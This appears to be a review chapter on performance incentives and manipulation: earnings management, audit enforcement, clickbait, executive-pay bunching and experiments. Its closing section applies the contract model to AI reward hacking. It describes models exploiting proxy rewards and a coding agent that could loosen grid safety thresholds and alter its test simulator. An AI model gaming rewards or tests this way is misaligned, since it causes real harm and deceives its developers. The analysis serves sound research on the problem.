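A naive principal never adjusts her bonus to k, so manipulation under her scheme falls as k rises. By the earlier condition, a small improvement in the measure stops hurting her once k exceeds 1 + h/c. With c = 0.8 and h = 0.4, this threshold is 1.5, although her bonus remains worse than no bonus until k reaches 2. Higher manipulation costs protect her from her mistake, but she is unlikely to pay for inspectors to raise them because she ignores manipulation.

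### A second way to manipulate

Agents usually have more than one way to raise a score. Suppose teachers can get last year's paper, or can arrange for weak pupils to be absent on the day. Let the two methods have costs k₁ and k₂ and direct harms h₁ and h₂. Teachers use each method until it no longer pays, at b/k₁ and b/k₂, and the best incentive strength becomes

b* = (c − h₁/k₁ − h₂/k₂)/(1 + 1/k₁ + 1/k₂).

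Making old papers harder to get raises k₁, which raises b*. Because keeping weak pupils at home is no harder than before, the higher b* leads teachers to do more of it.

For example, let c = 0.8, with k₁ = 1 and h₁ = 0.2 for old papers, and k₂ = 2 and h₂ = 0.4 for absences. The best bonus is 0.16. If the district then writes new questions every year and k₁ rises to 4, the best bonus rises to 0.31. Use of old papers halves from 0.16 to 0.08, while manipulation through absences doubles from 0.08 to 0.16. Total manipulation hardly changes, but surplus rises from 0.03 to 0.09.

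The district gains because it knew how much harm absences do when it chose the higher bonus. If it had underestimated that harm, the new questions could have left it worse off, but only if the true h₂ were above about 1.1, nearly three times the district's estimate.

In companies, the equivalent of the old paper is accounting earnings management, which changes how the accounts record past transactions. The equivalent of the absences is real earnings management, in which a manager changes the transactions themselves, for instance by cutting research or maintenance to lift this year's profit. *Earnings Management, Conservatism, and Earnings Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2011) explains that accounting effects on profit usually reverse in later years, but real earnings management tends to cost the firm cash that it never gets back. Accounting standards often can't prevent real earnings management,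 because they can't distinguish a normal transaction from one that a manager made to influence the figures.

Managers seem to use one method of manipulating earnings more when they use another less. Wagenhofer (2023), in *Analytical research in accounting*, points out that they may be aiming at a particular profit figure and choosing the least costly mix of methods to reach it. Detailed rules may also prevent accounting tricks while encouraging managers to design transactions around the rules. Neither explanation involves a change in incentive strength.

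Wagenhofer and Ralf Ewert proposed a different explanation in 2005. Tighter standards reduce accounting manipulation, which makes reported profit a better guide to a firm's value. The share price therefore responds more strongly to each dollar of profit, so a manager who cares about the share price gains more from each dollar of profit added by cutting research. The mechanism is the same as in the linear model, except that investors' trust takes the place of the bonus.

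The earlier credit-score example, where lenders settled on a weight of 0.68 and an average squared error of 0.32, gives a rough idea of how large these effects are. Suppose investors read profits in the same way, and all managers can also cut research equally easily. If tighter standards double the cost of accounting tricks for everyone, the weight settles at 0.85. Accounting manipulation falls by 38 per cent and investors' error drops to 0.15. But managers cut research by about a quarter more than before, and the resulting loss rises by 54 per cent if it grows with the square of the cut.

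Whether shareholders benefit depends on how much the better information is worth to them, and the theory can't settle that in general. Ewert and Wagenhofer's survey concludes only that standards which leave managers less discretion may reduce welfare. Researchers should at least be able to tell the explanations apart. If the share price drives the substitution, prices should follow profits more closely after a reform, even though managers are distorting more real decisions. To test whether managers are trying to hit particular figures, Wagenhofer suggests looking at firms that just beat a benchmark.

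Real decisions can suffer even when pay depends on a contract and not on the share price. Krapp, Schultze and Weiler, in *Real versus accounting earnings management*, model a manager who decides this year how much to invest in a project that pays off next year. The manager discounts next year's pay and so invests too little. But the manager can, at some personal cost, bring part of the project's profit forward into this year's accounts and collect a bonus on it sooner. Stricter rules make this harder and so remove a reason to invest.

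Suppose the ideal investment is 1, the bonus rate is 0.8 in both years, and the manager values next year's pay at half its face value. Krapp and colleagues' formula gives an investment of 0.48 under the loosest rules they consider, and 0.40 under rules so strict that no profit moves forward. The best bonus rates also change with the rules, but they prove that investment still falls. Most of the shortfall in this example comes from the manager's impatience. If the firm can also reward something like the number of patents, and the manager doesn't mind risk, investment reaches the ideal level under any accounting rules.

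### Stronger enforcement and weaker audits

In the linear model, raising k changes only the agent's cost and the bonus. In practice, other people may also respond. Ewert and Wagenhofer (2016), in *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality*, study a firm whose accounts go to an auditor and then to a public enforcement body, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In their model, stronger enforcement always reduces manipulation, but it can lower both the firm's value and the quality of its reports, even if the enforcement is free.

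Part of the reason is that the auditor looks for both manipulation and accidental errors in the accounting system's records, whereas the enforcer checks only whether the report matches those records. When enforcement is weak, strengthening it makes the auditor more careful, because an enforcement action is costly for the auditor too. When enforcement is already strong, managers manipulate so little that the auditor has less reason to be careful and does less work. Accidental errors that a thorough audit would have caught then stay in the report.

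Manipulation also sometimes corrects a mistake. Suppose 80 of 100 firms have done well, but the accounting system wrongly shows a low profit for 30 per cent of them. It correctly shows a low profit for 90 per cent of the 20 firms that have done badly. Of the 42 low figures, 24 are wrong, so managers who changed low figures to high ones at random would make reports more accurate more often than not. The enforcer sees only the system's figure and objects to every such change unless the auditor can show that the higher figure is right. This example assumes a poor accounting system. With a good one, most changes from low to high would overstate the firm's profit.

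Even so, perfect enforcement in the model always gives a higher firm value than no enforcement, and the best level generally lies somewhere between. In the published version, *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2019), the direction of enforcement's effect depends on how risky production is, how the accounting system errs, and how much more the auditor covers than the enforcer. In a still milder later summary, Wagenhofer concludes that stronger enforcement improves reports except where a firm's internal controls work badly.

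In a related model, stronger enforcement can increase manipulation, not just make reports worse. Wagenhofer describes 2020 work with Stefan Schantl in which investors can sue over misleading accounts. Stronger public enforcement always reduces private litigation, which can weaken the total deterrent and lead managers to misreport more. In the linear model, this corresponds to a regulator lowering k while trying to raise it.

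### When competition uses up the effort

In the linear model, productive effort is bg whatever k is, so costlier manipulation never takes effort away from useful work. It can do so when agents compete for a fixed prize. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for a platform's recommendation. Among the posts that users are willing to consume, the platform recommends the one that will get the most engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. Creators can raise engagement through quality, which users like, or through tricks such as misleading headlines, which users dislike but which are easier to produce. When all users are alike, the average quality of what they consume falls as tricks become more costly.

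In this model, winning with tricks such as clickbait always takes less effort than winning with quality, so a creator keeps adding tricks until users are about to leave. The creator can then add more only by improving the post enough that users will tolerate them. As a result, higher-quality posts also contain more clickbait.

Competition fixes how much creators spend in total. If a creator could expect to make a profit, a rival could outbid them with a slightly more engaging post, so on average creators spend as much as the recommendation is worth. When tricks are free, all of that spending goes into quality. When tricks cost something, creators still use them, because anyone who stopped would lose to a rival who kept using them. The money spent on tricks comes out of the same total, which leaves less for quality.

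The table applies the model to two creators. Being recommended is worth 1 to a creator. A post with neither quality nor tricks is worth 1 to users. Each unit of quality costs the creator 1 and adds 1 to users' benefit, while each unit of tricks subtracts 1 from that benefit.

| Cost of a unit of tricks | Average quality consumed | Average tricks | Average benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
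| 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.19 |

As tricks become harder, quality almost disappears, but users are better off because tricks decline by more than quality does. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms publish their engagement formulas, since this would make tricks easier and so might improve quality. In this example, it would improve quality but harm users. Even in the bottom row of the table, users get a far smaller benefit than the 1 they would get from random recommendations, which give creators no reason to use tricks.

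The result on quality also depends on users being alike. When users differ widely in how much clickbait they tolerate, creators target different groups, and quality can be close to zero even if tricks are free. To test whether quality and tricks are correlated, Immorlica and colleagues used survey responses from 1,730 Twitter users. Angrier tweets had somewhat more favourites, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in personalised feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. This is weak evidence, because the paper treats favourites as a sign of quality, but people may favourite a tweet because it is angry.

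### Reasons to tolerate some manipulation

The revelation principle is a standard argument that a principal should make manipulation impossible if she can do so at no cost. Suppose that under some pay scheme a manager whose true profit is 11 always reports 12. The firm could instead pay a manager who reports 11 whatever it now pays for a report of 12. Everyone would end up in the same position, without the lie. Wagenhofer notes that the argument requires full commitment, contracts of any form, and unlimited communication.

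It also assumes that a false report uses no resources. When manipulation does use resources, whether the principal's best contract prevents it depends on how its cost rises. Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, considers an entrepreneur who can secretly borrow money to inflate the profit that a financier sees. The best contract leads to no manipulation if each dollar of inflation costs the same, but sometimes allows it if each additional dollar costs more than the last.

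For example, suppose profit can be 10, 11 or 12, and inflating it by 1 costs the entrepreneur 1.5, while inflating it by 2 costs 4. To prevent all manipulation, the financier can pay at most 1.5 more for each extra unit of profit, so the entrepreneur gets at most 3 more for a profit of 12 than for a profit of 10. If the financier tolerates some manipulation, it can instead pay 4 for a profit of 12 and nothing for less. An entrepreneur with a profit of 10 then gains nothing by inflating it, but one with 11 will spend 1.5 to collect 4.

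Suppose hard work raises profit from 10 to 12 half of the time, and a profit of 11 occurs 2 per cent of the time with or without it. Hard work is worth 2 to the entrepreneur under the contract that allows manipulation and 1.5 under the one that prevents it. Allowing manipulation wastes 0.03 on average. If the work costs the entrepreneur 1.8, he will do it only under the contract that allows manipulation. The financier can't stop an entrepreneur with 11 from lying by paying 2.5 for an honest report, because an entrepreneur with 10 would then spend 1.5 to report 11. If one step cost 2 and two steps cost 4, the financier could pay 2 for an honest report of 11 without giving anyone a reason to lie, and would not need to allow manipulation.

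The shape of the cost also affects whether a better measure increases manipulation. In the linear model, the first bit of manipulation costs almost nothing, so any bonus leads to some. Lauzier explains that an earlier model by Crocker and Slemrod shares this feature, and that only a flat wage prevents lying there. Suppose instead that every unit of manipulation costs a teacher 0.5. A bonus of up to 0.5 then causes no manipulation, and a larger one causes as much as the teacher can manage. The district would raise the bonus as its test improved, stop at 0.5, and never see any cheating. Whether better alignment increases manipulation therefore depends on whether small manipulations cost little, as they probably do in schools, where a teacher can start by giving a student a hint.

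Povel and Strobl (2024), in *Lying to Speak the Truth*, go further and give a case where the principal wants manipulation because of the information it carries. A manager chooses whether to work hard, which affects whether the firm's eventual cash flow is high. Before the cash flow arrives, the accounting system produces a noisy report on it, and the manager can turn a bad report into a good one at a personal cost. The board sets that cost when it designs the firm's controls, and could make manipulation impossible for free.

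An honest report would be useless for setting pay, because the cash flow will reveal everything the report does about the manager's effort, and more accurately. The board can make the report useful by paying a bonus only if both the report and the cash flow are good. Faking the report is then worthwhile only for a manager who has a good enough chance of a high cash flow. In the paper's illustrative figures, a manager who sees a bad report still has a 42 per cent chance of a high cash flow after working hard, but only a 3 per cent chance otherwise. The board makes manipulation just costly enough to deter the manager who hasn't worked hard. A good report is then partly evidence of hard work, so the board can motivate the manager with less pay.

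Tolerating manipulation saves the firm only a little in pay. If manipulation ruins one in ten of the high cash flows it affects, the formulas imply that expected pay falls by about 2 per cent for managers who work hard and 13 per cent for those who don't. But the firm also loses some cash flow. Povel and Strobl find that tolerating manipulation is best when this damage is slight, and in intermediate cases when effort is only moderately productive. When effort is highly productive, the board wants most managers to work hard. Most bad reports would then lead to manipulation, so the board does better to prevent it.

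They suggest this could help explain the spread of clawbacks, which have the right two-part structure and let a firm take back a bonus if later results are poor. But clawbacks became common after the financial crisis, when boards had more obvious reasons to want them.

A manager may also use manipulation to add private information to a report. Ewert and Wagenhofer (2016), in *Why More Forward-Looking Accounting Standards Can Reduce Financial Reporting Quality*, show that a more forward-looking standard can disturb the smooth profits a manager prefers, making the manager less willing to include that information. Earnings management could restore the smoothness, but it is too costly for the manager, so investors learn less from reports under the better standard.

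### Which results depend on commitment

Ewert and Wagenhofer's survey separates contract models, in which the parties are bound by terms agreed in advance, from market models, in which prices follow investors' current beliefs. Who can lose when k rises depends on which type of model applies.

A principal who can commit to the old bonus can't lose from a higher k alone, for the same reason that she can't lose from better alignment. If she raises the bonus and agents turn to another form of manipulation, she accepts it because the higher bonus still leaves her better off. Investors who trust profits more can't promise to ignore them, so the extra research cuts in the 2005 model happen whether or not they are good for shareholders. The firm could limit these cuts only by making its managers care less about the share price.

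In the enforcement model, the firm commits to its pay scheme, but nobody commits the auditor to a level of effort. A rule fixing how thorough audits must be would prevent the auditor from cutting back, but the firm would still lose the manipulation that corrects mistakes. In the clickbait result, quality falls because creators compete under the platform's formula, not because the platform lacks commitment, since it uses the same formula throughout.

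Commitment matters most for contracts that tolerate manipulation. Lauzier rules out renegotiation, and in Povel and Strobl's model, the board fixes its controls before the manager signs. Once the manager has worked hard, the board would gain by tightening those controls, since it would protect the cash flow and pay fewer bonuses. A manager who expected this would have less reason to work hard.

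## Evidence from firms and laboratory experiments

In the model, principals put more weight on better measures, heavier weights lead to more manipulation, and the principal usually gains anyway. Researchers have mostly tested these claims one at a time, because few data sets show what both the principal and the agent do.

### Do better measures get more weight?

Managers at American car dealerships earn a large part of their pay through bonuses, and the owners decide what those bonuses reward. For *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2007) sent surveys to 1,203 dealerships and received at least one reply from 326. New-car sales managers had an average salary of about $34,000, and their main bonus averaged about $54,000 when it paid out. Nearly all the main bonuses were commissions, often just a fixed percentage of profit, so these contracts are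 close to the linear one in the model.

The managers rated each measure from 1 to 5 on several properties, including how much it motivated them to manipulate it and how much it encouraged cooperation with other departments. A one-point better rating on manipulation was associated with a bonus about 8,800 dollars larger, and a one-point higher rating on cooperation, a rough indicator of alignment, with an additional 11,300 dollars. Bonuses were also larger when factors outside the manager's control had less influence on the measure. But dealerships did not give less weight to measures that encouraged a short-term focus, perhaps because they wanted quick sales.

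These results support the link from better measures to stronger incentives, but they come from a single survey and rely on the opinions of the people receiving the bonuses. A manager may think well of a measure because it produced a large bonus. The study also measures incentive strength by the size of the bonus, because commission rates on different measures are hard to compare, but a bonus depends on the score as well as the rate.

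Both problems are less serious for the result on manipulation. At a given bonus rate, a measure that is easy to manipulate should produce higher scores and larger bonuses, and a higher rate should make managers feel more tempted to manipulate. Either effect would make bonuses larger where measures are easier to manipulate, but the survey found that they were smaller. Owners therefore seem to set lower bonus rates when a measure is easy to manipulate.

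Dealerships also gave rewards that were not set by a formula. Between a fifth and a quarter of managers received a discretionary bonus, and supervisors' judgment also affected promotions and raises. Gibbs and colleagues asked managers whether missing the target on their main measure would hurt their autonomy, pay rise, promotion prospects or continued employment. Missing the target was more likely to hurt each of these when the measure was easy to manipulate.

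Gibbs and colleagues interpret this as deterrence. During the year, a manager learns things that nobody could have foreseen when writing the bonus formula, and can use them to inflate the measure. A supervisor who notices can later withhold a promotion. In an earlier draft, Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004) similarly conclude that discretionary bonuses help reduce the incentive to manipulate.

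However, the survey question was about the consequences of missing a target, not of cheating to reach it. A manager who could lose their job over a bad figure has a strong reason to manipulate it. The correlation might therefore exist because harsh consequences cause manipulation, and the survey data aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Some dealerships added a second or third bonus. These bonuses tended to be larger when their measures encouraged cooperation better than the main bonus's measure did. They were also larger when their measures were harder to manipulate than the main one, but the evidence for this is weak because the estimate was only about one and a half times its standard error.

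### Do stronger incentives and sharp targets bring more manipulation?

Manipulation under a linear bonus is hard to detect from scores. If everyone raises their score by b/k, the distribution moves up but keeps its shape. Manipulation is easier to detect when teachers receive a lump sum B for reaching a threshold. For a teacher who would otherwise miss the threshold by d, closing the gap through manipulation costs kd²/2, so it is worthwhile if d is less than √(2B/k). With k = 2 and B = 0.09, only teachers less than 0.3 short will manipulate. Scores will then be unusually scarce just below the threshold and bunched at or just above it.

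Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2017) looked for this pattern in executive pay in *Compensation goals and firm performance*. Their 2015 draft covers 29,591 grants of cash, stock or options at 974 large firms between 1998 and 2012. Firms were much more likely to narrowly beat an earnings-per-share goal than to narrowly miss it. In random samples of 50 grants, 1.3 more results on average fell within about a cent above the goal than within about a cent below it.

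Profit goals showed the same kind of bunching, but sales goals showed little or none. Bennett and colleagues explain that fixed costs make a shortfall in profit easier to close. For example, a firm with sales of 100 and costs of 90 has a profit of 10. A 5 per cent shortfall would be only about 0.5 for a profit goal, but about 5 for a sales goal.

The sales results also suggest that even a measure that is hard to move will move when enough money depends on it. Executive grants usually have a threshold, where pay jumps from zero, and a higher target, where typically only the rate at which pay rises with performance changes. Sales figures did bunch just above the threshold.

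Bunching at targets where pay doesn't jump needs another explanation. Bennett and colleagues found that chief executives who missed their targets were more likely to be forced out the following year. Good results also led to higher targets later, which gave executives a reason not to beat the current target by much. A board that looked only at its bonus formula would therefore underestimate how strongly the measure affected executives' incentives.

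Bunching alone does not prove manipulation, because executives close to a goal may work harder, and boards may set goals they expect executives to reach. But firms that narrowly beat their earnings goals also had smaller increases in research spending and unusually high accruals, which are accounting entries that separate reported profit from cash received. Extra effort would not obviously cause either. Bennett and colleagues still caution against reading these comparisons as causal, since firms choose both their goals and how to meet them.

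In a summary of the article, Gopalan (2017) recommends that boards use several metrics, avoid jumps and kinks in pay, and judge executives' performance relative to that of other firms. Bunching was weaker with several metrics and absent with relative goals. This may partly be because executives couldn't target a precise result. Someone who has to outperform rivals doesn't know exactly what figure will be enough, so they can't stop just above it. A smooth pay schedule would also remove the bunching, even if every executive continued to manipulate a little.

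Ma and Olson (2026), in *Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, observe one type of manipulation more directly. In the third quarter, US companies must report their best estimate of their tax rate for the whole year. If the rate then falls in the fourth quarter, after-tax profit rises. Suppose a firm expects a pre-tax profit of 100 million dollars and a tax rate of 25 per cent, which would leave 75 million after tax. If its chief executive gets a bonus when after-tax profit reaches 76 million, lowering the tax rate to 24 per cent is enough to trigger it. Comparing the two rates shows roughly what profit would have been without the late adjustment.

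Ma and Olson found that firms made upward adjustments almost entirely under plans that paid a lump sum at the threshold, and mainly when they would otherwise have missed it. The incentive to adjust fell sharply once a firm reached the threshold. Firms that ended the year below it tended to raise their tax charge, which can make a future bonus easier to earn.

The pattern fits the model's assumption that agents respond to the reward for the next unit of the measure, not to the total bonus. But the sample is small, because Ma and Olson collected the contracts by hand and used only plans that rewarded after-tax profit under standard accounting rules. Boards also choose whether to pay a lump sum, so firms with such plans may differ in other ways. A change in tax law late in the year could also alter the rate without manipulation, though this should mostly add noise.

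### Does closing one route open another?

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US financial reporting rules after a series of accounting scandals. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that manipulation through accruals rose from 1987 until the Act and then declined. Real earnings management, such as cutting research, fell before the Act and rose after it. After the Act, firms that just met important earnings benchmarks relied less on accruals and more on real earnings management than similar firms had before.

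This would be expected if managers switched methods when the law made accounting tricks riskier. But the Act applied across the country at about the same time, so comparing the years before and after it can't separate its effect from those of the scandals, recession and recovery around then.

Manipulation is also hard to measure. Ma and Olson argue that accruals reflect a firm's economic circumstances as well as manipulation. Researchers usually try to remove the effect of those circumstances by comparing firms in the same industry, but a shock that affects one firm often affects its competitors too, and the competitors may also be manipulating. Measures of real earnings management have a similar weakness, since a firm may cut research simply because its prospects have worsened.

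The executive-pay data are some evidence that managers can use both routes, since firms just above their goals had higher accruals and smaller increases in research spending. The data don't show that closing one route pushed managers into the other, or that share prices had begun to follow profits more closely, as they should have if a stronger incentive caused the switch.

### What happens when an experimenter changes the alignment

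*Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts* (Nuño-Ledesma, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that varied alignment and incentive strength separately. An earlier draft (Nuno-Ledesma, 2020) gives the design and results in detail. The 88 student participants acted as agents and chose how much effort to put into two tasks, A and B. A computer played the principal.

Half of the participants worked under a well-aligned measure and half under a badly aligned one. In the first group, value was 9.7 times effort on A plus 27 times effort on B, and the measure was 3 times effort on A plus 4 times effort on B. In the second group, the weights on A and B were 8 and 58 in value but 10 and 2 in the measure. The alignments were 0.96 and 0.33, close to those of the two school tests. Everyone played 16 rounds at a high rate of pay for the measure and 16 at a low rate. The high rate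 was best under the well-aligned measure, and the low rate was best under the badly aligned one.

The participants responded to the measure much as the theory predicts. With the badly aligned measure, raising the rate increased average effort on A from 19 to 50 units, but effort on B, which was far more valuable, rose only from 5 to 13. At the higher rate, another unit of A cost the agent about 50 points and created value of 8.

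The principal's raw profits aren't comparable between the groups, because the second group's efforts were worth more per unit. In the table, profits and rates of pay are on the scale of the linear model, where the ideal surplus is 0.5. The observed profits are estimates for the middle of each block of rounds, calculated from the regressions in Nuno-Ledesma's draft.

| Alignment, c | Incentive strength, b | Predicted profit | Observed profit |
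|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

A principal who replaced the poor measure with the good one and kept the rate the same would go from 0.08 to 0.34. Raising the rate as well would bring her to 0.44. As in the earlier worked example, most of the gain comes from changing the measure.

Nuño-Ledesma emphasises that weak incentives reduce profit less than expected when the measure is well aligned, and suggests that this may help explain why they are so common. In theory, setting b too high reduces profit as much as setting it too low by the same amount. Without manipulation, the loss is (b − b*)²/2, or about 0.20 for either mistake in the table. The observed losses were smaller but similar to each other, at 0.11 for the weak incentive and 0.13 for the strong one. The strong incentive was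 more dangerous because the principal with the poor measure had little profit to lose.

Some of the principal's profit came at the agents' expense. On average, the agents earned less than the outside option the contracts were designed to match, because the effort they chose differed a good deal from what would have been best for them. They couldn't refuse a contract, whereas real employees might leave. The experiment also gave agents no way to raise the measure without creating any value, so it tests how effort responds to alignment, not how manipulation does.

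The same is true of *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, a field experiment by Hong, Hossain and colleagues with 126 workers in Chinese factories. According to Nuno-Ledesma, the workers raised their output in the ways that earned them more money and neglected aspects of quality that were hard to measure. This neglect supports the part of the theory that explains why a better-aligned measure is valuable.

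### Contracts that hide the weights

A principal might try to prevent gaming by not telling agents exactly how she will reward them. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to keep the content of civil service examinations unpredictable so that candidates would study everything. They also describe how American law schools rose in a published ranking with known weights. Some cut their full-time intake to raise their students' median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

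Their model has two tasks, and the principal wants the agent to do a reasonable amount of each. The agent finds one of them slightly easier, but only the agent knows which. Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between algebra and geometry, and is paid 10 dollars for each hour spent on either. A teacher who finds an hour of geometry 1 dollar more burdensome than an hour of algebra will teach only algebra.

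Now suppose the district announces that, after the teaching is over, it will toss a coin to decide which subject pays 18 dollars an hour and which pays 2. A teacher who taught only algebra would get either 180 dollars or 20. Dividing the time equally would guarantee 100 dollars but add a burden equivalent to losing 5 dollars. A teacher who dislikes risk enough will choose a more equal division, though probably not a perfectly equal one. The district has to compensate the teacher for the remaining risk through the salary.

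Ederer and colleagues prove that opacity is sometimes better than any transparent linear scheme, for example when the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other. But a transparent contract is better if the principal knows the agent's preferences, the agent isn't risk-averse enough, or the principal doesn't care enough about balance between the tasks. In their main version, the principal must also commit to the coin toss, although they find that similar schemes work under other assumptions about commitment.

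In this model, gaming mainly means concentrating on the easier task, which is closer to neglect than to manipulation. In the linear model, hiding the weight on a single measure would do little to reduce manipulation. A teacher who is indifferent to risk would respond to the average bonus rate and manipulate as much as before. A risk-averse teacher would manipulate less but also work less, and the ratio of manipulation to work would still be 1/k. Keeping the questions secret would lower that ratio, because it makes last year's paper less useful and so raises k.

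The article is purely theoretical, so it does not estimate how often real agents are risk-averse enough for the benefits of opacity to outweigh its drawbacks.

### Measuring manipulation and the principal's payoff together

None of these studies improves a performance measure, lets a principal reset the incentive, and then records both manipulation and the principal's payoff. The dealership survey shows what owners chose but not whether their choices were profitable. The executive-pay studies examine how agents responded to goals that boards had already set. In Nuño-Ledesma's study, a computer played the principal and had no decisions to make.

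Research on hospital report cards comes closer to testing the claim. Ederer and colleagues cite work by Dranove and others, which found that publishing hospitals' results increased gaming, with providers avoiding sick patients or seeking healthy ones, and reduced the welfare of patients and society. This is evidence that new information can lead to manipulation and harm. But the work compares publishing results with not publishing them, rather than a well-aligned measure with a poorly aligned one. Patients also can't commit to ignoring a report card, so the case is closer to the markets where the weight on a score depends on how much people trust it.

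An experiment could fill the gap by adding to Nuño-Ledesma's design a third choice that raises the measure but not value, and letting human participants set the rate of pay. In the earlier example of a district that trusted its new test too much, the principal lost only by raising b far above its best level. The experiment would show how many people do that. The analysis would need to account for fairness, since Nuño-Ledesma notes that people in earlier experiments shared gains generously when both principal and agent were human.

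## Applying the contract model to AI training

Developers usually start with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and train it to produce outputs that score higher on a proxy reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a separate reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Training also includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, mainly to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. The penalty also helps keep the language fluent. It depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

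Let b be the weight on the reward relative to the penalty. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this the reward strength. In its formula for the fully trained model, an output's probability is proportional to its probability under the base model times e^(br), where r is the output's reward. One more point of reward makes an output 2.7 times as likely relative to the others at b = 1, and 20 times as likely at b = 3.

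In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) interprets the penalty as an adjustment cost. The penalty can take exactly the same form as the agent's cost of effort in the linear contract model. Suppose the productive efforts and the manipulation in the base model's outputs follow independent normal distributions around zero, with a variance of 1 for each effort and 1/k for manipulation. The formula then gives average effort of bg and average manipulation of b/k after training, as in the contract, and the KL divergence is |e|²/2 + km²/2.

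The manipulation cost k is therefore high when the base model rarely produces exploits, which are outputs that raise the reward without doing what the developers want. Penalties also raise k. A detector that removes half of the reward gained from an exploit reduces manipulation to b/(2k), just as doubling k would.

| Contract | AI training |
|---|---|
| Performance measure | Proxy reward |
| Incentive strength, b | Optimisation pressure: the weight on the reward, or the length of training |
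| Manipulation, m | Reward hacking |
| Manipulation cost, k | How hard exploits are to find and how heavily developers penalise them |
| Salary | None |

### What does not carry over

An employer's pay has to cover the effort a worker puts into cheating, but a developer pays a model no salary. Computing time costs about the same whether the model learns to solve problems or to cheat, so the developer loses only through the direct harm that manipulation causes.

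A bonus also leaves the agent's tastes roughly unchanged. A teacher who drills pupils for 60 dollars a point can stop when the bonus ends. Training changes the model's dispositions, which remain when nobody is computing a reward. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can lead a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and the model can transfer this strategy to other tasks. Direct harm in AI training therefore includes harm in later use, and reducing the pressure afterwards does not undo it.

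People also read unwritten terms into a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine somebody whose contract pays only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, she will walk around it, because law and custom imply that she shouldn't break things. A robot with the same reward but without that background will knock the vase over. The contrast is less sharp than it was in 2018, because today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about such norms, but a model that has learned a norm may still violate it when the reward favours something else.

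In the linear model, manipulation grows smoothly with b. In training, it can increase more abruptly, because a model may not find an exploit until late. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites earlier experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

A developer can fix the reward and how hard to train on it before a training run, so commitment is less of a problem in AI training than in markets where the weight on a score depends on how much people trust it. But a developer who trusts a new proxy more than the old one may train harder on it in the next run.

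### How much pressure to apply

Because the developer bears no effort costs, the formula for surplus needs to change. The version below is an illustration, not a published model. Value is still bc. If each unit of manipulation did the same harm h, the payoff would be b(c − h/k), so the developer should either not train at all or train without limit. For there to be a best level of pressure, harm has to grow faster than manipulation. Let it be Hm²/2, where H sets its scale. The developer's payoff is then

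W = bc − Hb²/(2k²).

Accelerating harm is plausible in at least some settings. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent can reduce their number by loosening the safety thresholds, and it can pass the tests by altering the simulator. Slightly looser thresholds might do little damage, but much looser ones could lead to a catastrophic blackout.

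The payoff W peaks at pressure b = ck²/H, where manipulation is ck/H and the payoff is c²k²/(2H). When pressure is set to maximize the payoff, a better proxy therefore increases both manipulation and the payoff, as in the contract model.

In the contract, manipulation eventually falls as k rises and manipulation becomes harder, because the agent's effort costs keep the bonus below c. In AI training, only harm limits the pressure, so manipulation at the optimum always rises with k. Doubling k quadruples the best pressure, doubles manipulation and quadruples W. If a developer improves the defences, resets the pressure to its new optimum and then finds more hacking, this does not show that the defences have failed.

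Marklund and colleagues prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a proxy that carries very little information about what people want can be designed so that optimising it is better than no optimisation, provided the optimisation pressure is low enough.

The peak is hard to find because the proxy reward keeps rising beyond it. A naive employer stops at b = c because effort is expensive, but a naive developer, who ignores manipulation, expects a payoff of bc and has no reason to stop before the computing budget runs out. Excessive pressure therefore seems more likely in AI training than excessive bonuses in firms. If the budget alone determines b, however, a better proxy doesn't change b and can only help.

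A better proxy can do harm only if pressure responds to alignment. Suppose the developer sets pressure in proportion to alignment, b = βc. The payoff becomes βc²(1 − βH/(2k²)), so a better proxy lowers the payoff only if β exceeds 2k²/H, twice the best value of β. The table shows rounded results for H = 1 and β = 3.

| k | c | Pressure, b | Manipulation | Value | Harm | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
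| 1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.08 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.43 | 3.65 | −1.22 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.35 | 2.43 | 0.91 | 1.52 |

Manipulation rises by half in both cases, but the developer loses when k is 1, where the threshold for β is 2, and gains when k is 2, where the threshold is 8. In the losing case, W was already negative with the old proxy, so the developer should not have been training on that proxy.

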